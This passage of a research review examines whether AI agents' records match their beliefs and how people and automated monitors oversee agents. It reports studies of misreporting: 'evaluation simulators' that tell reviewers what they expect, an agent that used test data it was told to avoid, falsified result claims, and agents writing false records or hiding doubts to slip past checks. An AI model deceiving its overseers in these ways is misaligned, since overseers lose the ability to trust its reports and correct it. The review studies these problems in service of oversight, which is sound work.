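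All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure by how much, the researchers predicted the true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction also varied by task. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 22% on heart disease and close to zero on diabetes.

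Rounding may explain part of this. A model that states 30% for anything between 25% and 35% would fail the test without concealing anything.

A second test checked whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations of model and task clearly passed, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues prove that, on the cases examined, a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable from a roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. They add that the model could still be misreporting on purpose. A model that stated a false probability and then acted to match it would pass.

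### Reporting a wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the small open model gpt-oss-20b as an agent on a task that takes many steps. The model saw a text map of a 9×9 grid and had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The map showed the whole grid, so the model never had to guess where the walls were. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

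The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position, key and door from the model's internal activations. They also inferred from its moves which situations it preferred. The *belief-action gap* combines the two:

R = max over a′ of E[V(T(s, a′))] − E[V(T(s, a))]

The agent's move is a, T(s, a) is the situation that results from making that move in s, and V is the inferred value of that situation. E is the average over the positions that are possible according to the probes. The gap is zero when the agent made the best move given its apparent beliefs and preferences.

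The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. The model's moves improved by this measure even though the probes located it less precisely after reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the grid.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. On positions not used for fitting, the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The researchers also fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions, so the two scales may not match.

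A comparison in a related four-room grid gives a clearer idea of how much information went unused. A program trained to predict the best move from the model's activations was right 96% of the time, while one trained to predict the agent's actual move from the same activations was right only 45% of the time. The activations evidently contained the information needed to choose a good move, but the model may never have learned to combine it, as the first program did from correct answers.

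The clearest mismatch is in three moves where the agent walked into a wall, although the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases come from a small set selected mostly for failures, and Okcu and colleagues present them as illustrations. Asking directly about the wall may also have led the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved. Either way, an overseer who had read only the report would have expected a different move.

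To see how 1,276 decisions formed, the team also interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model settled on its move. The preferred move had nearly always stopped changing before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. Changes in the preferred move also had little to do with corrected facts. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with a change in whether one of the model's reports about the grid was correct.

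### Why the results differ

Capability probably explains part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found that a single belief predicted weak models' answers much less well, and gpt-oss-20b is a small model from 2025. In an earlier study, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are now old models, how traits such as age would affect people's generosity in a money game. When the models then played the game as invented people with those traits, they often didn't behave as they had predicted.

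The tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out once it has the facts. After estimating the probability that a patient has kidney disease, it has little left to do before deciding on a test. In the grid, the map supplies the facts, and the hard part is turning them into a route. The archive job involves both kinds of work. Whether the copy is complete is a yes-or-no judgement, and the record may match the decision well. Writing a command that deletes only the archive is more like finding a route, so an agent could have accurate records about every folder and still delete the wrong one.

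"Belief" also means different things in these studies. Smolin and Wilder infer it from a model's answers, so for them a belief is whatever best predicts those answers. Okcu and colleagues mostly read it from activations, which can contain information that never affects an answer. A model could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Finally, these studies mostly asked for the belief and the action in separate queries. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B. They had each model reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the rounds. Probabilities also usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same round of reasoning.

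If an overseer opens a new conversation and asks why the agent deleted the archive, the answer is therefore likely to reflect what the model believes in that conversation rather than what it believed when it deleted the archive. A record written during the original run should be a better guide to those earlier beliefs, but none of these studies tested records that an agent wrote in one session and used in another.

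### Truthful answers and honest answers

Developers might try to make the record match the model's beliefs by training the model to report what it believes. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem precisely and prove a limit on what training can guarantee.

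An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if Y really is y. It is *honest* if y is the value that the agent considers most likely:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world, and o is what it has observed. A football referee who believes and repeats an assistant's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. An agent that believes a folder is missing and writes "the copy is complete" is dishonest, even if the folder is found later.

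Rewarding true answers may train honesty, because under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to work out the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. However, whoever gives the rewards can only reward answers they believe are true.

A company might train an agent to label its records by having a reviewer grade the labels. During training, the reviewer can examine both servers and never makes a mistake. One agent labels the copy complete when it believes the copy is complete, while another does so when it expects the reviewer to believe that. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an *evaluation simulator*. Both agents get perfect grades in training, and their labels differ only later, on a job where the agent can tell that a file is corrupt and the reviewer can't.

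Two theorems describe the problem:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. For instance, if the reviewer accepts any copy of the right size, an honest agent loses marks on damaged copies.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

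The second theorem follows from the example because both agents do as well as possible in training, so an indifferent method does not favor the honest one.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its main theorem, which rules out only certainty. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator, so honest agents could still be the usual result.

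The most doubtful assumption is that training is indifferent between solutions that score the same. Real training methods favour some of these solutions over others, for example because they are easier to learn. If reporting its own view is easier for a model than predicting the reviewer's, training might reliably produce honesty. But predicting the reviewer's view could be easier, since a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting what people will say.

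The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on the agent's behaviour. If researchers could read beliefs from a model's activations, they could reward honesty directly, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. But the grid experiments show that a probe may find information in the activations that does not affect the decision.

Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. One is that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. A real agent might divide up the world differently from its developers, which would make it unclear what counts as an honest answer. The definition of honesty also requires only a single best guess, so an agent that is 51% sure the copy is complete would be honest to report that it is complete. Anyone about to delete the original would want to know about the 49% chance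 that it isn't.

### Marking claims in the training data

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose building the difference between what is true and what people say into the training data. Typed memories make a similar distinction between facts and reported claims, but only after a model has finished training. The design, which they call Scientist AI, works in four steps:

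1. A program turns each item of training data into one of two kinds of statement. A *factual observation* records a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, with details such as the date. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act.
2. A model called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could account for the data. When somebody has made a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true.
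3. A second model, the Predictor, gives each proposal a probability and learns from how well the proposals explain the data.
4. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing it would make a specified harm more likely than staying silent would. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

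Q(y | x) ≈ P_0(y | x, D)

where Q is its answer about statement y in context x, D is the marked data, and P_0 contains the probabilities assigned before seeing any data.

In the archive example, the colleague's message would be recorded as a communication act, and whether anybody uses the archive would remain a hidden fact with a probability. A user could then ask whether the archive is in use, or what the colleague would say about it, and get different answers. An evaluation simulator asked whether the archive is in use would in effect answer a question like the one about what the colleague would say.

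This only works if the Predictor learns to treat a plain statement about the archive as a claim about the archive itself, rather than as a prediction of what a well-informed person would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that real facts give the shorter explanation. One fact about a chemical compound can explain many papers, translations and measurements, while a theory about what people say has to explain each source separately.

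The argument seems strongest in subjects with plenty of direct measurements. If nearly all the evidence is claims and the sources share a mistake, "what experts say" could explain the data about as well as the truth does. Bengio and colleagues call their view a premise that still needs testing. They suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim.

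Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with Friedl's, say their design only partly mitigates the problem. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, but the Predictor might hold beliefs that never appear in those words. Unlike an indifferent training method, the one used in Bengio's design has a single best answer to every question. But the initial probabilities help determine that answer, so the design relies on them favouring facts over predictions of what people would say.

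### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that their system can be safe without fully solving this problem. The Predictor can learn to forecast that an answer would cause harm, but training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. They call this *consequence-invariance*. It rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world, a common way to train agents.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, which here means one that leaves too high a risk of the specified harm despite the guardrail. The main theorem bounds the chance of this:

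Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If we sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any group.

The bound follows from these definitions in a few lines, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Nobody can calculate either one directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages, all of which the guardrail would have to miss. If each miss had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

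They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration shows why it shouldn't, since all 10,000 estimates come from the same network and a single learned blind spot for gradual harm could cause every mistake. They expect C to be small because training doesn't directly favor dangerous Predictors, but they haven't measured how often it produces such blind spots.

The argument also requires that the data be informative and that nobody selected them to steer the system. With a perfect Predictor, the guardrail must be safe over a whole sequence of answers, since many small risks can add up even if each is acceptable. "Safe" is relative to the evidence in the data, so the argument doesn't cover a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.

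The theorem also doesn't cover harms that one honest mistake could cause. A single wrong prediction could lead a model to delete an archive that somebody still needs, and the theorem offers little protection against that.

### The missing marking step

Bengio and colleagues describe what the program in the first step must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it or report a trained system.

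The marking is hard to specify. One of their examples of a factual statement is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is inferred from many observations, not measured directly. A strict reading of their definition would make almost every textbook sentence a communication act. A table in a scientific paper raises a similar question, because the researchers measured the values but the reader has only their word for it.

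Marking doubtful items as claims is the safer default, as it is in a typed memory, because the Predictor has to treat anything marked as an observation as certain. A training set is so large that a model would presumably have to do much of the marking, and models already record claims as facts when they write memories.

### Holding an agent to its record

An overseer can use a record without knowing what the model believes. When an inspector signs a statement that a lift is safe, the building's owner can hold the inspector to it without knowing what the inspector privately thought. Software can similarly compare each of an agent's actions with its earlier records and stop any action that conflicts with them.

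Before every move in the grid, the agent could record whether the next cell was blocked, and a program could refuse any move into a cell recorded as blocked. If those records had matched the model's separate reports, the program would have stopped all three moves into walls, without anyone having to decide whether the report or the move showed what the model believed.

In the archive job, an agent that records "nobody uses the archive" as an assumption commits itself to not treating that claim as established. If it has since learned more, it must add the new evidence and change the record before the deletion tool will run, which leaves a dated entry for the overseer to examine.

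Writing a record may also change what the agent does. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the reasoning from a different decision, it put about 60% to 67% of its probability on the move that went with that reasoning and 13% to 17% on its original move. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct nearly always changed its preference when it was undecided, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure of its eventual move. Editing the activations directly had much less effect.

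Requiring an agent to write down its reasons just before it acts could therefore make its actions match those reasons. A wrong or planted sentence would influence its actions in the same way. The sentences studied were part of the model's own reasoning, though, and the experiments on uncertain records suggest that a label retrieved from memory often has less influence.

Commitments also have a serious weakness, because an agent that writes a false record and acts in line with it creates no conflict for the software to catch. An evaluation simulator could do this on every job that its reviewer can't check. The software therefore also has to compare important records with evidence the model didn't write, such as the access log or the output of a file comparison.

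An agent is also committed only to what it writes down, so it could leave out its doubts to avoid trouble. A contract can prevent this for the most important questions, such as whether anyone has used the archive since 12 March, by requiring the agent to answer each one before the deletion.

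## Does typing help people and monitoring systems oversee agents?

An overseer can quickly look up information in a typed store that might take hours to find in a transcript. It is less clear whether overseers then catch more mistakes. Researchers have tested lists of assumptions, structured traces and searchable work logs on people and on automated monitors, but none of these studies varied only the labels on an agent's records.

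### Querying the archive records

Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete. In the typed version of the archive store, its conclusion "safe to delete" depends on three records: the hypothesis that the copy is complete, the colleague's message, and the assumption that nobody has started using the archive since.

The overseer can see what the agent is taking for granted by running a program that starts at "safe to delete", follows the links back and lists every record that isn't a fact. Here it lists those three lines. With only a transcript, the overseer would have to read several sessions and notice that nobody had asked about the archive since March. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes similar queries for formal arguments, which let an auditor look up the evidence supporting a claim, the version of the model that drafted it and the person who approved it.

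The links can also be followed forwards. If the colleague was thinking of a different archive, a search for everything that rests on the message returns "safe to delete" and any other plan built on it, such as switching off the old server in June. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) similarly traced a real mistake. Their research agents save a checkpoint of every action. An AI auditor found that one agent's model used predictions from test data it had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which the agent had downloaded them. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and reran the work with tighter restrictions.

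Software can also act on a label without waiting for a person. If the contract requires "nobody has started using the archive" to be a fact but the record is still labeled an assumption, the deletion tool does not run and reports why. Song usefully counts an inconclusive check as a failure whenever the condition concerns safety.

All of these queries depend on links that somebody has recorded. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) reconstructs such links from a coding agent's log, using types such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports", so that a reviewer can trace a claim to the files and tests behind it. An ordinary program extracts the messages and tool calls, but a model groups them and draws the links, so Kim and colleagues call the groupings and links an interpretation. They demonstrate the system on two sessions and don't measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

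### Showing people the agent's assumptions

Overseers rarely read everything an agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing typed records. In its first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and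 only three of those participants noticed. A typed store could have labelled that price as an assumption.

The team later built an interface that lists the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary list of steps. Half the answers were wrong.

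Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with only the list of steps. The published averages imply that they caught the error in 13 of 24 cases under both conditions. The difference came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the list. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

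The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Wrong labels in a typed store would probably mislead reviewers in the same way.

With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate loss of accuracy or a large gain. Participants could use the web, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit. The new interface also included highlighted screenshots and extra links, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of stating assumptions.

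### Structured traces and provenance

Gains were larger in studies where people could see the structure of an agent's work. These studies are indirect evidence about typing, because the displays showed steps and data flows instead of the status of each belief.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, drew a coding agent's steps as a tree. Twenty participants answered questions about what had happened in ten sessions, using the tree for half the sessions and the usual text log for the rest. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, turned finished office tasks into diagrams and asked 20 participants whether each task had succeeded. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors they had inserted into a research paper. Four reviewers had only the paper and its code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor.

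| Study | What the added display or tool provided | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements and assumptions | Answers judged correctly | 77% | 73% |
| Yan and colleagues | Tree of steps | Questions answered correctly | 95% | 76% |
| Wu and colleagues | Diagram of steps and data | Jobs judged correctly | 65% | 30% |
| Queen and colleagues | Checkpoints and an AI auditor | Inserted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |

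Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues also answered faster with the tree, taking 44 seconds per question compared with 100 with the log. But they knew from the questions what to look for, whereas an overseer usually has to work that out.

Every job in the study by Wu and colleagues contained an error, so a participant who rejected every job would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the diagrams cause false alarms, but it does show which errors they expose. When a job sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, participants noticed in five of six sessions with the diagram and one of six without. In another job, the agent read the existing customer reviews but never used them to filter out duplicates. The diagram showed that these two steps weren't connected, but participants noticed the error in only two of six sessions with the diagram and none of five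 without.

A missing link in a typed store would probably be just as easy to overlook. Participants did best when they compared several kinds of evidence. Those who checked the diagram and the output against other evidence judged correctly in 11 of 13 sessions. In the two sessions where participants relied on the diagram alone, they judged wrongly.

Queen and colleagues report the largest gain, but it is the weakest evidence about record-keeping, because an AI auditor did much of the searching and each group had only four people.

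### What automated monitors do with records

Queen and colleagues also tested the auditor on its own. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three AI research systems and falsified 25 at a time to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the false ones by checking the system's log. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and the team's own checkpoints as the log, the F1 score was 0.965, compared with 0.268 without the log.

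Scores were lower on the other two systems' logs, especially with weaker auditors. Those logs often contained the evidence, but it was scattered. In one report, the team had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because no single record connected the relevant experiments. However, the three systems had done different work, so how the logs were organized may not explain the whole difference.

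Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested the effect of a single field in a record. Six agents in a simulated supply chain each handled one step and filed a report. One step introduced a defect, and an auditor had to name that step. Any agent that raised an alarm reported its observations and a "suspected origin", and Arslan compared the auditor's accuracy with and without this last field.

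| The agents' suggestions | Auditor correct with the field (%) | Auditor correct without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent named the true origin | 4.1 | 45.2 |
| At least one agent named it | 70.5 | 55.7 |

These results are for agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. When the suggestions were wrong, stronger auditors (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5) also did better without the field, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points.

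The overall effect of hiding the field is

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ_wrong + P(right) × Δ_right

where P(wrong) is how often no agent names the true origin, and Δ_wrong and Δ_right are the changes in accuracy in the two cases. With the figures in the table, hiding the field helps if P(wrong) is above about 26%. The threshold varies by setting. In a second simulation, of software delivery, hiding the field had no clear cost even when the agents were right.

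Although the field was called "suspected", the auditor chose one of the agents' suggestions 95% of the time. When no defect existed but an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor wrongly blamed a step in 34% of cases with one group of agents and 63% with the other. Labelling a conclusion as a hypothesis may therefore do little to stop a monitor from adopting it, much as some agents ignore labels on their own memories. A safer design for the archive would let the monitor judge from the program's message and the access log before it sees the conclusion "safe to delete".

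### Attention and upkeep

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agent runs lasted 84 minutes on average and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Half of the 14 researchers in the study said their own agents sometimes produced too much to review completely.

Atlas displays a run as a tree of the options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with the tree and 3.8 with a chat log, although the log contained the same options. Three participants preferred the log for keeping track of where they were. Suh and colleagues measured opinions and workload, not whether participants found more errors with the tree.

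A typed store can also grow too large for its overseer to review carefully. An overseer can easily check three assumptions behind a deletion, but would probably skim a list of 300. The store could list only the assumptions that an irreversible action depends on, though somebody would then have to decide which actions count as irreversible.

Writing, linking and rechecking records also takes tokens and time. If a store takes W tokens or seconds to build and saves S each time an agent uses it, the savings equal the initial effort after W/S uses. Lin and colleagues, who tested memory on 3,075 questions, likewise conclude that reuse makes up for the effort of construction. A store used for a single short job may never save as much as it took to build.

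Careless upkeep can also make an agent perform worse. Lin and colleagues give an example involving a piece of software, an audit and a joint release, in which the audit later becomes invalid. Changing only the audit record brings the expected loss to zero. Resetting the software record as well makes the agent repeat finished work in half the cases, which adds 1/8 to the loss.

### Longer context and stronger models

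A model that can read its entire history might not need a structured memory, and comparisons from 2026 partly support this for question answering. On the 81 scientific papers in the test by Sheverev and colleagues, the memory system Graphiti scored highest because it could return up to 2.6 million characters of raw text per question, not because of its knowledge graph. With a limit of about 30,000 characters, the graph scored 5.27 out of 10, while simple retrieval scored 7.25.

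Two structured memories scored higher than simple retrieval on a second collection of 252 papers when all three searched by meaning alone. After the researchers added keyword search, the three scores were within 0.03 points of each other. Lin and colleagues found that the best kind of memory depended on the task. Neither study compares typed records with an untyped store that holds the same text.

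Structure has a clearer advantage when old conclusions stop being valid. In the Fallout tests, recording dependencies prevented far more mistakes than showing the agent its whole flat memory. Fallout was designed to test such dependencies, so it shows the advantage at its largest.

The strongest alternative for oversight is to keep the complete log and have a capable model list the assumptions when somebody asks, much as LEDGER builds its graph. This avoids most of the upkeep and may be enough for occasional reviews. But the model can only guess at assumptions the agent never wrote down. A deletion tool also needs a record's status before it runs, so at least the records behind irreversible actions need labels in advance.

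### Signed audit records

Labels and logs are poor evidence if somebody can quietly change them afterwards. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, present AgentBound, which issues a signed receipt for each decision about an agent's action. Before the action runs, the system checks the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the target site's description of what the action does. Each check can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest result applies. The receipt has five parts:

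Receipt = (Action, Governance, Judgments, Outcome, Signatures)

The governance part identifies the exact version of each set of rules and includes a cryptographic hash of the owner's rules. The agent and AgentBound sign the receipt and store it in a log that allows only additions. An outside auditor can later apply the same rules to the same action and confirm the decision.

For the archive, a receipt could prove that the deletion took place under rules that required a restore test, but not that the test result was correct or that nobody was using the archive. Adding the identifiers and statuses of the relevant records to the receipt would at least show what the store contained at the time. Kaul and colleagues also assume that the signing keys stay secret, that every important action goes through the check and that nobody can tamper with the log.

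### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. This category would normally include an agent that screens CVs, as in one of the tasks Wu and colleagues used, but usually not one that deletes an old archive.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

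Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require the companies that supply and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require epistemic labels or links between conclusions and evidence.

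A typed store wouldn't satisfy Article 12 if the model chose what to write in it, because the model could leave out a tool call or a failed check. The surrounding software would have to log those events itself. Typed records could then make the log easier to interpret, as long as retracting a record didn't erase its history.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. A list of the assumptions behind a decision could help them interpret it, but they would still need a working way to stop the agent, and the time and authority to use it.

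Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A company that shows its reviewers typed records therefore has good reason to test whether the labels make the reviewers overconfident, as the green ticks may have done in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.
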